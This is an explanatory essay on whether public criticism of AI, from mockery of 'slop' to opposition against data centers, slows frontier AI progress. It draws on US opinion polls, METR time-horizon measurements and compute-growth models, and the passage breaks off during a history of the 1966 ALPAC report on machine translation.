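# Does Public Criticism Slow AI Development?

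## The claim that criticism does not slow AI

Public criticism of artificial intelligence (AI) ranges from jokes about AI-generated pictures to lawsuits and campaigns against AI data centers. Meanwhile, companies have kept releasing more capable systems. Some writers hold that public criticism does not affect how fast AI improves. Others say it will slow AI or already does.

The strong claim is that calling AI output "slop" (a dismissive word for low-quality content that AI produces in quantity) has no effect on the speed of AI development. Speed here means how fast frontier capability (what the most capable AI systems can do at a given date) improves. If this is true, each new ability arrives on the same day it would have arrived without the criticism.

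Weaker versions of the claim allow that criticism has some effect. Criticism might lower adoption, meaning how many people and organizations use AI and how much they use it, while the best systems keep improving at the same rate. It might also change which products get built. For example, a company could drop an unpopular video app and use the same chips for a coding tool. Either effect could still affect research, since companies fund research partly with revenue from users or with money from investors who expect that revenue.

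The claim that criticism has not slowed AI so far is also different from the claim that it cannot. Evidence that AI has kept improving is relevant to the first claim, but much less relevant to what a larger or angrier public could do.

### The word "slop"

People were calling AI output slop by 2022, according to Scientific American's *The Slop Cycle*. *Word* (O'Toole, 2024), a post to a mailing list about American English, records an early use in print from January 2024, when the Rolling Stone writer Robert Evans described "synthetic information" as the fancy term for AI-generated slop. That May, a poet and technologist who writes as "deepfates" remarked on X that slop was becoming the word for unwanted AI content, as spam had for unwanted email.

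The software developer Simon Willison took up the idea a day later in *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content* (Willison, 2024), which reserved the word for material that someone generates mindlessly and pushes on people who did not ask for it. Later that month, Willison hoped "slop" would do what "spam" had done and make it clear to people that they were behaving badly. Willison, who likes language models and builds software with them, was criticizing a publishing habit and did not call for slower AI research in either case.

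A New York Times article of June 2024, which The Star reprinted as *First came 'spam'. Now, with AI, we've got 'slop'* (2024), brought the word to general readers. Its examples included Google's suggestion that nontoxic glue would make cheese stick to a pizza. Merriam-Webster chose "slop" as its word of the year for 2025. By then the word's meaning had broadened. The dictionary's president, Greg Barlow, called it "almost a defiant word when it comes to AI" (Deseret News, 2025), and Scientific American complained that people now apply it to everything AI makes, including good work. It is often hard to tell whether a person who says "slop" today is criticizing a bad picture or rejecting the whole technology.

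Contempt for slop has not kept people from watching it. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), a study of how people understand the word "slop", opens with a one-minute AI video, viewed 186.5 million times, about a love triangle among cats. *Why Slop Matters* (Kommers, Duede and colleagues, 2026) attributes the growth of such material mostly to how cheaply it can be made and how easily it can be found. AI makes it almost free to produce content for audiences that were once too small to be worth serving, and people will put up with mediocre content when finding it takes almost no effort. If that is right, insults leave the main cause of slop in place, because they do not make it more expensive to produce.

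### Bad output and dangerous technology

*Quality criticism* is the complaint that AI output is bad or useless. For example, when people mocked Google's AI for suggesting glue on pizza, they showed Google what to fix and gave it a reason to fix it. This kind of criticism could leave the speed of development unchanged or even increase it. It could slow development only indirectly, for instance by persuading so many people that AI is useless that funding ran out.

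*Opposition* is action meant to stop or restrict AI, such as protests, boycotts, lawsuits, votes and permit fights. Suppose residents persuade a county board to refuse a permit for a data center. The company loses computing power it had planned on, whatever the residents think of its chatbot. It learns nothing from the refusal that would improve its models. How much the refusal harms the company depends on whether it can build somewhere else, and how soon.

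Criticism that AI works badly can conflict with criticism that it is harmful. Someone who believes that AI is useless has little reason to fear that it will take people's jobs, and a campaigner against dangerous AI needs the public to believe that it works. Americans have moved somewhat toward thinking that it works, but their view of its harm has barely changed. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) compared answers from 2023 and 2026. The share of Americans who said AI performs worse than people fell by seven points for driving a car, six for financial advice and five for medical advice, although respondents still rated people above AI on every task compared. The share who said AI does more harm than good went from 40% to 39%.

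### Denial, resistance and stigma

Louis Rosenberg, a longtime AI researcher who runs an AI company, comes closest to the strong claim. He made his case in two similar essays in VentureBeat and Big Think in late 2025. He says this wave of criticism began that summer, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and casual users judged it by its surface flaws. In his account, commentators then declared that progress had stalled and AI was a financial bubble, and called its output slop.

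Rosenberg answers with evidence about capability and investment. In a survey from late 2019 and early 2020, computer scientists gave a 75% chance that AI would be able to write simple programs, such as a standard routine for sorting a list, by 2033. Models could do this years earlier. Rosenberg also reports that GPT-5 got a perfect score and finished ahead of every human team at the 2025 world finals of a programming contest for university teams. He cites a Deloitte survey in which 85% of organizations had raised their AI investment in 2025 and 91% planned to raise it in 2026.

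Rosenberg thinks people who say AI is failing are in the first stage of grief over the prospect that humans will no longer be the most intelligent beings. "Denial will not stop this," he writes, and he adds that it will leave people less prepared for the risks. He has warned about superintelligence for more than a decade and feels that AI is getting too smart too fast.

In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, the political writer Yascha Mounk takes much the same side. He describes people who call AI incompetent, people who call it a "stochastic parrot" that strings words together by probability, and people who expect it to have little economic effect. But he also gives an example that fits the weaker claim about adoption. He argues that AI now matches highly skilled doctors at some diagnostic work, yet medical practice has hardly changed because of strict regulation and a profession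 with every incentive to protect itself. Mounk expects this resistance to give way eventually. Until then, it holds back the use of AI in hospitals while the models continue to improve.

Most of Rosenberg's evidence establishes that AI improved while people were criticizing it. The strong claim also requires that AI would have improved no faster without the criticism. The investment figures are his best evidence, because they concern a cause of progress. As long as organizations keep raising their spending, criticism has not cut off the money. But critics could slow AI if they reduced that spending, and a survey of plans for 2026 does not show whether they will succeed later.

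Emily Bender, a computational linguist and co-author of *The AI Con*, replied to Rosenberg in January 2026 with *Resistance Isn't Denialism* (Bender, 2026). She objects that the word "denial" portrays critics as frightened or ill informed, when in her view they understand the project well enough and are refusing it. She cites activists who organize against very large data centers, labor organizers who fight employers that impose AI on workers without giving them a say, and artists who fight the taking of their work. Other critics help shape rules on data and labor, and some policymakers listen to them, though Bender grants that the industry's money also buys policymakers' attention. She also declines to test AI products for the companies that sell them.

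Rosenberg and Bender are partly discussing different things. Rosenberg writes about the belief that AI is failing, which does not stop anything by itself. Bender's list consists of actions, and several of them affect things that AI companies need, such as building sites and training data. But she does not argue that this resistance has slowed the best systems. She would probably reject the question, since she disputes that "AI" is a single thing. Her stated aims are to prevent harm and to help people make better decisions about the technology, and critics could achieve both without changing frontier capability.

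In May 2023, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued in an essay contest entry that hostility to AI would slow the technology itself. The contest question was how likely it was that someone would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the full range of human mental work, by January 2043. Miller complained that forecasters think hard about technical difficulty but simply assume that talent, money and hardware will keep growing. He thought those resources were fragile because they depend on AI research being respectable.

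Miller argued that AI would cause outrage, most likely through lost jobs, through sexual uses such as fake pornography of real people, and through violence. The outrage would spread easily because decades of films had already taught the public to fear thinking machines. He expected people to come to see AI research as evil, and their moral disgust to extend to anyone who dealt with the researchers. Many researchers would leave, since they are used to prestige and have other well-paid careers open to them. Investors would begin to treat AI as some of them treat tobacco or weapons, and suppliers, from chip sellers to law firms, would withdraw. Bans would become easier to pass, and also easier to enforce because colleagues and neighbors would report violators. Miller thought such a backlash could slow AI more than severe regulation could, and that it would make AGI by 2043 much less likely.

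Readers objected at the time that the internet and video games had caused plenty of moral alarm without being generally banned. They also argued that human cloning, one of Miller's examples of a stigma that worked, offered uncertain gains, whereas a small improvement in AI can bring immediate ones, and that at least one government might decide its security required AGI. Miller answered that behavior genetics and intelligence research had also promised great benefits before political attacks crushed them. He added that a few million committed people would vastly outnumber the AI industry, but said he was very unsure whether moral instincts could organize people on a global scale.

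The effect of criticism depends heavily on how intense the hostility is. Miller had in mind stigma like that attached to sex offenders and arms dealers, with landlords refusing to rent to AI researchers and parents disowning them. Ordinary dislike might not lead to any of this, and mockery might be even less likely to, since people rarely shun someone for making a bad product. Rosenberg could therefore be right that sneering at slop changes nothing, even if Miller is right that moral condemnation would change a great deal.

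### How hostile the public is

In the newest general poll, the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 American adults on September 24–28, 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% said AI technology in the United States is developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said too quickly. Another 27% thought the pace was about right, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

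Other pollsters get similar answers. The Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults in February 2026 whether AI was advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report in *Americans and AI 2026* that 63% chose "too quickly", only 2% chose "too slowly" and 16% chose "not sure". In a YouGov (2026) poll of May 9–11, 71% said "too fast".

The most useful series for tracking change over time comes from Pew Research Center, which has asked since 2021 whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In the latest survey, *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% felt both equally. It covered 3,488 adults on June 22–28, 2026, with a margin of error of 1.8 points. The share who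 were more concerned jumped from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, during the first months of OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, and has stayed within two points of that level since.

The total is flat because opposite changes in different age groups offset each other, as McClain and Park (2026) show in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. The table lists their figures alongside Gottfried and colleagues' figures for ChatGPT use.

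| Share of US adults | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited, all ages | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| More concerned than excited, ages 18–29 | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| More concerned than excited, ages 50–64 | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| Ever use ChatGPT, all ages | 18% | 23% | 34% | 44% |

Pew changed the wording of the ChatGPT question in 2026, so the last step in that row may be a little off.

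Gallup's survey with Bentley University, covered in Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* in late July 2026, shows a different trend. Respondents say whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each. The "more harm" share fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose back to 39%. Only 9% now say "more good". Gallup reports that the "more harm" share among adults under 30 rose from 30% to 47% over the three years, so the two series agree about young adults.

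In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 55% said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, 11 points more than a year earlier, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). This is higher than Gallup's figure, probably in part because 52% of Gallup's respondents choose a middle answer. One could cite Gallup or Quinnipiac to argue that Americans turned against AI in 2026, or Pew to argue that they did so in 2023 and have not changed their views since. It seems safest to say that hostility has been widespread since 2023 and has clearly grown among the young.

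Worry about jobs, the first of Miller's triggers, is even more common. In Pew's June survey, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, and 79% of Gallup's respondents expected the same within ten years. But none of these questions measures moral stigma. Someone can think AI is moving too fast and still be glad if their daughter got a job at an AI company. In the AP-NORC poll, about half of adults also said the government should make promoting technological innovation a high priority.

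More people are also using AI. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of American adults used AI chatbots by February 2026, up from 33% in 2024, and that 24% used them every day. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that between April and November 2025, the share of adults who used AI daily for personal activities rose from 14% to 21%, while the share who never did fell from 51% to 38%. Opinion has soured most among young adults, but 57% of adults under 50 use ChatGPT, compared with 28% of older adults.

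Many people who use AI are also pessimistic about it. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* found that 17% of Americans expect AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade, while 42% expect a negative one. In the detailed results, light users are about as likely to expect a negative effect as people who never use AI (47% and 46%). Heavy users are less pessimistic, but more of them still expect a negative effect (34%) than a positive one (23%). Dislike of AI has not stopped adoption from growing, but it may have slowed that growth, since nobody knows how many people would use AI if they trusted it more.

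Many people who want AI to slow down do not expect it to. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed American adults in 2025. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, but a majority believed someone would build superhuman AI anyway (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota who worries that self-driving trucks will take his job, said in an Associated Press report carried by Fortune, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

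## How progress is measured and what a slowdown of its inputs would do

People who want AI to slow down can influence its pace if their hostility deprives AI companies of computing power, researchers, data, or the money to pay for them. How long a shortage of one of these delays a new ability depends on how they combine to produce progress. Researchers have rough models of this, and results from 2026 have already cast doubt on one of them.

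### What companies need to improve AI

Compute, the computing power that companies use to train, test and run AI models, is the easiest input to count. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, points out that companies use the same chips to serve customers and do research, so compute used for one is not available for the other. Research compute goes into the long training runs that produce new models and into experiments that help researchers find better training methods. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, cite an estimate that the compute used for frontier training runs grows four- to fivefold a year.

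Research labor grows more slowly. Whitfill and colleagues use a growth rate of 1.6-fold a year for OpenAI's staff. AI models now do part of this work, which makes labor harder to count. Data means the text, pictures and code that models learn from, and the practice problems and human ratings that companies use later in training. Companies need money for all of these inputs, so a loss of funding could reduce them all at once, while a refused building permit affects only compute.

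Compute and labor together also improve algorithms, which determine how much a company gets out of each chip. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, which would let a company match last year's result with less than a third of the compute. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

### Time horizons

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length means the time a skilled person needs. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then has an AI agent attempt each task six times and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success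 to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

The two hours in a two-hour time horizon refer to how long the tasks take people. AI agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the AI can do any two-hour job, because the tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and all are self-contained, with answers that a program can check. METR compares the human times to those of a new hire or freelancer, since someone who already knew the project would be faster.

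*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on November 20, 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks models can finish (their time horizon) is doubling about every 3.6 months. In January, METR (2026) had found that time horizons doubled every 196 days, or about six and a half months, from 2019 to 2025.

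| Model | When METR published its estimate | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a work week |

If a work week is 40 hours, the time horizon grew about 17-fold in 15 months. That is a little over four doublings, which fits the 3.6-month doubling time fairly well.

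The individual values are much less certain than the trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), by a forecaster who works at METR, gives a range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The range is wide because METR had few very long tasks and had only guessed how long people would need for some of them. In May, METR warned that its task set gave unreliable results above 16 hours, and the November update added longer tasks.

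*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. An error that inflates every time horizon by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate. A bias that grew with task length could still distort the trend, for instance if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test that.

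Each doubling of the time horizon may also not be an equal step. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of the time a human needs. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the earlier growth may therefore have been easy, but this cannot explain the recent speedup, since the best models had passed 30 minutes long before.

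### The capability index and a dissent

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, because a single test is useful only for a while. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) notes that a bad model and an extremely bad one both score 0% on a hard test, and that most tests become too easy within a few years. The paper links tests through the models that have taken several of them, and estimates the models' ability and the tests' difficulty together. This puts an old model and a new one on the same scale even if they never took the same test.

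Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores on this index of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The order depends on the subject. Fable 5.1 led Astra by 167 to 164 on software engineering, while Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics. Unlike hours, these points have no everyday meaning, so the index is mainly useful for ranking models and seeing whether progress is speeding up or slowing down.

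Both measures rely heavily on tasks whose answers are easy to check, which the writer Ramez Naam thinks makes them badly misleading. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with OpenAI and Google data on how well AI does work inside those companies. Naam converts capability index scores into time horizons and gets 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate for the best models in September 2026. He says this is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own work, which would put that estimate at about 12 minutes. The OpenAI figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the usual extrapolations would suggest.

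If Naam is right, AI is further from doing a researcher's whole job than it appears from the charts. His numbers are a good reason to read "a work week" as a work week of well-defined, checkable tasks. They are not evidence that progress has stopped, and four months of data from one company is weak evidence of a trend.

### Progress sped up while opinion got worse

Progress has sped up, at least on tasks whose results can be checked. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three measures of capability, with the acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, which companies had tried to improve. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test that recent training methods had not focused on, though it had too little older data to be confident in that result.

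METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on unpublished evidence from inside the company. METR concluded that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

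Over roughly the same period, Gallup found that Americans became more negative about AI, and Pew found the same among young adults. So hostility has not been strong enough to outweigh everything that pushed AI forward. But AI might have improved faster without that hostility, and Rosenberg's evidence doesn't rule this out either.

If hostility had cut the growth rate of time horizons by a tenth, they would have doubled every 3.2 months without the hostility instead of every 3.6. Nobody could see that difference on a chart, because reasonable changes to the analysis can move the doubling time by nearly as much.

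Faster progress could itself increase hostility to AI. A model that can do a week of programming gives people more reason to worry about their jobs than one that can do an hour. Progress and hostility would then rise together even if the hostility was slowing AI down.

Progress also lags behind its inputs, because companies need time to turn new chips into better algorithms and finished models. If the hostility of 2026 reduces what companies build, the models released that year will show little sign of it. It is more informative to look at the inputs directly and ask what happens to progress when they shrink.

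### From compute growth to capability growth

Whitfill and colleagues offer the clearest answer for compute. They start with the 50% time horizon, *Y*. They assume that it depends on the compute used in training, *C*, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, *A*:

Y = F(A × C)

Doubling the efficiency of the algorithms therefore has the same effect as doubling the training compute. *F* can be almost any smooth function at this stage.

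When two quantities multiply, their growth rates add. (Growth rates here are continuous ones, so that halving a growth rate doubles the time it takes to double.) This gives:

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

Here γ (gamma) is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when *A* × *C* rises by 1%. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that γ is about 0.45, so doubling training compute with the same algorithms lengthens the time horizon by about 37%.

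Next they need to know how fast algorithms improve. They borrow a standard economic model of ideas, in which progress depends on the compute available for experiments, *E*:

growth of A = k × E^λ / A^β

The top of the fraction captures the benefit of running more experiments, and *k* is a constant. The bottom captures the fact that ideas get harder to find once researchers have found the easy ones. If experimental compute grows steadily, the growth of *A* settles at the rate where the top and bottom of the fraction rise equally fast. If algorithms improved faster than this, the bottom would grow more quickly than the top and slow them down. If they improved more slowly, the opposite would happen. At the settled rate:

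growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Whitfill and colleagues think this settling takes only months when compute is growing as fast as it is now. They also assume that companies divide research compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions. Then *C* and *E* both grow as fast as total research compute, *R*, and the pieces combine into one equation:

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R

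From 2019 to 2025, time horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates, so γ must have been roughly constant too. If γ stays constant, the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to that of compute, and halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of time horizons.

In this model, a company that kept all its chips but stopped adding more would eventually stop making exponential progress. Its algorithms would still improve, but more and more slowly, because harder ideas need more experiments. The most important question is therefore whether hostility slows the growth of compute.

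### How well the evidence supports the model

If γ is constant, plotting the logarithm of time horizon against the logarithm of training compute should give a straight line for models that use the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which include small and large models trained in nearly the same way.

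The line fits well. A single slope accounts for 91% of the variation across 30 data points, after allowing for different starting levels for each model family and test. Correcting for the Llama models, which were all trained on the same amount of data regardless of size, raises this to 95%. The data cover about four orders of magnitude of compute. But the line flattens somewhat at the top, and most of the time horizons are estimated from other tests. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the evidence decisive.

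The test also covers only the first half of the argument, from training compute to time horizon. It does not show that experimental compute is what improves algorithms. The historical data cannot show this either, because compute, staff and spending all grew quickly from 2019 to 2025, and almost anything that grew at a steady rate would appear proportional to the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues openly assume that compute is the bottleneck and labor is unimportant, partly because this keeps the mathematics simple. The assumption rules out the possibility that AI researchers could improve algorithms to produce better AI researchers, and so on, without needing ever more chips.

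An appendix to the paper adds human researchers to the model. With estimates for OpenAI, halving the growth of compute then cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. By the same arithmetic, growth in staff accounts for only about a tenth of the progress, so stigma that stopped OpenAI from expanding its research staff would slow the time horizon's growth by about 10%, as long as compute kept growing. But Geoffrey Miller predicted that many researchers would quit in disgust, which would be worse than a hiring freeze, and the remaining researchers might not be able to use all the compute well.

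### The forecast for 2033

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's own projection of its spending on compute through 2030, in which compute grows at about its old rate until around 2028, then more slowly. The model predicts that AI will complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, instead of 2029 if the old trend had continued. At an 80% success rate, the milestone comes seven years later than the trend suggests.

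The delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the progress toward them happens during the slow period. A milestone that AI reaches before 2028 would hardly be delayed. If the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real, the delays are even longer.

The results of 2026 are far ahead of this forecast. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every seven months from GPT-5's level in August 2025, it would reach a week around the beginning of 2028. GPT-6 Astra reached that level by November 2026. Even people who expected fast progress were surprised. In January, Cotra had guessed that AI would be able to complete 24-hour tasks at the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours.

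Going from a work week to a work month takes about two more doublings. At the current pace, AI would reach a work month in mid-2027. Even if the pace now fell back to seven months per doubling, AI would get there in early 2028, before the projected slowdown in compute has had much effect. The 2033 date therefore looks wrong unless progress stops soon or the newest measurements are badly off.

This contradicts the assumption that progress per unit of compute growth would stay the same. For the doubling time to fall from seven months to 3.6, the model requires compute's exponential growth rate to nearly double. Compute that had grown 4.5-fold a year would have to grow almost 19-fold a year, far faster than OpenAI had projected. Slower compute growth could still mean slower progress, since the slowdown hasn't happened yet.

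Something else must have sped up progress, and AI itself is a plausible candidate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR guessed perhaps 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic was due to AI. They calculate that overall progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help. Their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speedup by November 2026 below 4%. They now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

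METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) illustrates the speedup with a small experiment. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The task was narrow and had a clear score, and Naam would expect a smaller gain on messier work. People also remain necessary. After evaluating Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

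Better training on checkable tasks could also explain some of the acceleration. If companies concentrate on the kinds of tasks that METR uses, time horizons will rise faster than general ability. Either way, the pace depends on more than compute growth, so the proportional rule is best treated as a simple baseline.

### One-off losses and growth losses

The baseline is still useful for comparing different kinds of setbacks. A *one-off loss* is a single cut in an input, after which growth continues at the old rate. A *growth loss* is a lasting fall in the growth rate. The two have very different effects, though they can sound equally bad in a news report.

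Suppose that a company loses 5% of its compute because a county refuses to let it build a data center. Suppose also that its compute grows 2.5-fold a year, which is slower than the estimates for training compute above and so makes the loss more costly. The time *t*, in years, that the company needs to get back to where it was satisfies:

0.95 × 2.5^t = 1

The solution is 0.056 years, or about 20 days. The company then stays about 20 days behind the path it would have followed. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, its AI systems also end up about 20 days late. Losing 20% of its compute would delay the company by about three months, and losing half would delay it by nine.

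Now suppose that hostility lowers the growth rate of compute by 10% and keeps it there, perhaps because every new data center takes longer to approve. In the example above, compute would grow 2.28-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. Few people would notice this in the first year, but after three years the company would have 24% less compute than it would have had otherwise.

If progress is proportional to compute growth, a time horizon that doubled every seven months would instead double every 7.8 months. Five doublings, which turn a one-week time horizon into a 32-week one, would take about 39 months instead of 35. This delay of roughly four months is six times the delay from losing 5% of compute once, and it keeps growing, reaching nearly eight months after ten doublings. With the faster 3.6-month doubling time, five doublings would take 20 months instead of 18.

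A series of one-off losses can add up to slower growth. If hostility removed 5% of the company's compute every year, the company would fall another 20 days behind each year, which is equivalent to lowering its growth rate by about 6%. The effect of a campaign that stops a data center therefore depends heavily on whether the company builds a replacement at its usual pace or finds each later project harder too.

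### If AI speeds up its own research

Gan models a period in which AI already does much of the research. His paper is about whether rival countries could keep an agreement to pause AI, but the part about how AI improves is useful here. It covers the time from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In his equation:

speed of progress = research productivity × √(research compute)

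Because of the square root, quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed. Productivity increases tenfold over the period because better AI is better at research. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that the period takes 18 months at full speed.

The table compares the two models over an 18-month wait, with compute growing fourfold a year in both. The results for Gan's model come from putting the changes into his equation. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, five doublings take 18 months at the current pace.

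| Change to compute | Whitfill and colleagues | Gan |
|---|---|---|
| One-off loss of 5% at the start | 13 days later | 9 days later |
| Growth rate 10% lower | 20 months | 18.7 months |
| Growth rate 50% lower | 36 months | 22.5 months |

Losing compute slows progress much less in Gan's model than in Whitfill and colleagues' model, especially when the loss is large. If companies never added another chip, AI in Gan's model would still reach the end of the period in about 32 months, whereas in the other model progress would fade away. Once AI can improve itself using existing chips, a fight over new data centers may come too late to slow it much.

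Gan's model also implies that public hostility delays a company less if it stops only research than if it also stops construction. Suppose public pressure makes a company halt its research for six months at the start of the period, but it keeps installing chips. When it resumes, it has twice as much compute as it would have had at the same level of capability without the halt, so it makes progress about 1.4 times as fast. It finishes only about 2.4 months late. If it also stopped adding chips, the halt would delay it by the full six months.

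These numbers illustrate how the equation behaves and are not forecasts. Gan assumed the square root instead of estimating it, and took the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the group Lifland and his co-authors belong to. If experiments are a tighter bottleneck than Gan assumed, the effect of losing compute would be closer to what Whitfill and colleagues predict. AI systems that do research also run on chips, so a company that loses compute loses some of its research labor.

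## Past cases in which criticism slowed a technology

In 1966, a committee of scientists advised the US government that machine translation, the use of computers to translate between human languages, had no foreseeable practical benefit. By the end of 1975, the government was funding no projects in the field. This is the most direct example of how criticizing a computer's output can slow progress. Something similar happened to British AI research in the 1970s. Nuclear power and genetically modified crops also slowed, but their critics mostly argued that they were dangerous, and few said they did not work.

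### Why the US government asked for advice

In January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated 49 carefully chosen Russian sentences, using a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. Hutchins (2001) writes in *Machine translation over fifty years* that the demonstration had little scientific value but impressed people enough to bring large-scale funding to American machine translation. The sponsors were the Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Science Foundation (NSF), and they mostly wanted to read Soviet science.

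Many people predicted fully automatic translation within a few years. In 1960 Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had organized the field's first conference, argued that fully automatic, high-quality translation was impossible even in principle. Programs could not correctly translate sentences such as "The box was in the pen." A reader knows that this pen must be an enclosure, because boxes don't fit inside writing pens. Bar-Hillel argued that no program could make such choices without a vast encyclopedia of facts about the world.

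In October 1963, the three sponsors asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. The academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which first met in April 1964 under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. According to Hutchins's *ALPAC* (1996), two of the committee's members had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned with it. The others included linguists, a psychologist and an AI researcher. The critics in this case were a few experts chosen at the sponsors' request, and the general public had no part in it.

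### How the committee judged quality, speed and cost

The committee's report, *Language and Machines* (ALPAC, 1966), defined machine translation as producing useful English text from a foreign text without any human translation or editing. By that definition, nobody had yet achieved it for general scientific writing.

To measure quality, John Carroll, the psychologist on the committee, ran an experiment with six translations of passages from a Russian book, three by people and three by machines. His raters were 18 Harvard undergraduates who knew no Russian and 18 people who could read scientific Russian. Each rated 144 sentences, mixed so that nobody saw two translations of the same one. They first scored how intelligible a sentence was, from 1 to 9. Then they read the original (or, for the students, a careful translation of it) and scored how much it added to what they had understood, as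 a measure of how much the translation had lost.

The students gave the human translations average intelligibility scores of 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and the machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. A score of 5 meant that a reader could work out the general idea only after considerable study. Even the human translation that scored 8.21, which a translator had dictated quickly, was much more intelligible than the machine translations. The scores for lost meaning ranked the translations in almost the same order. Some machine sentences scored better than some human ones. Readers took about twice as long to read unedited machine output as they did to read human translations.

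The committee also printed samples in which one program turned guinea pigs into "the maritime piglets" and another turned the cells of different tissues into "cages of different fabrics". It called using unedited output "regressive and unkind to readers" unless doing so saved a worthwhile amount of money. Almost 60 years later, Simon Willison made a similar complaint about slop, that people push it on readers who never asked for it.

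Machine translation was also slow because people had to correct and retype the output. The Air Force's translation center took 109 days on average to process a document by machine, or 44 days if it was urgent. A government service that used freelance translators guaranteed 50 pages in 15 days.

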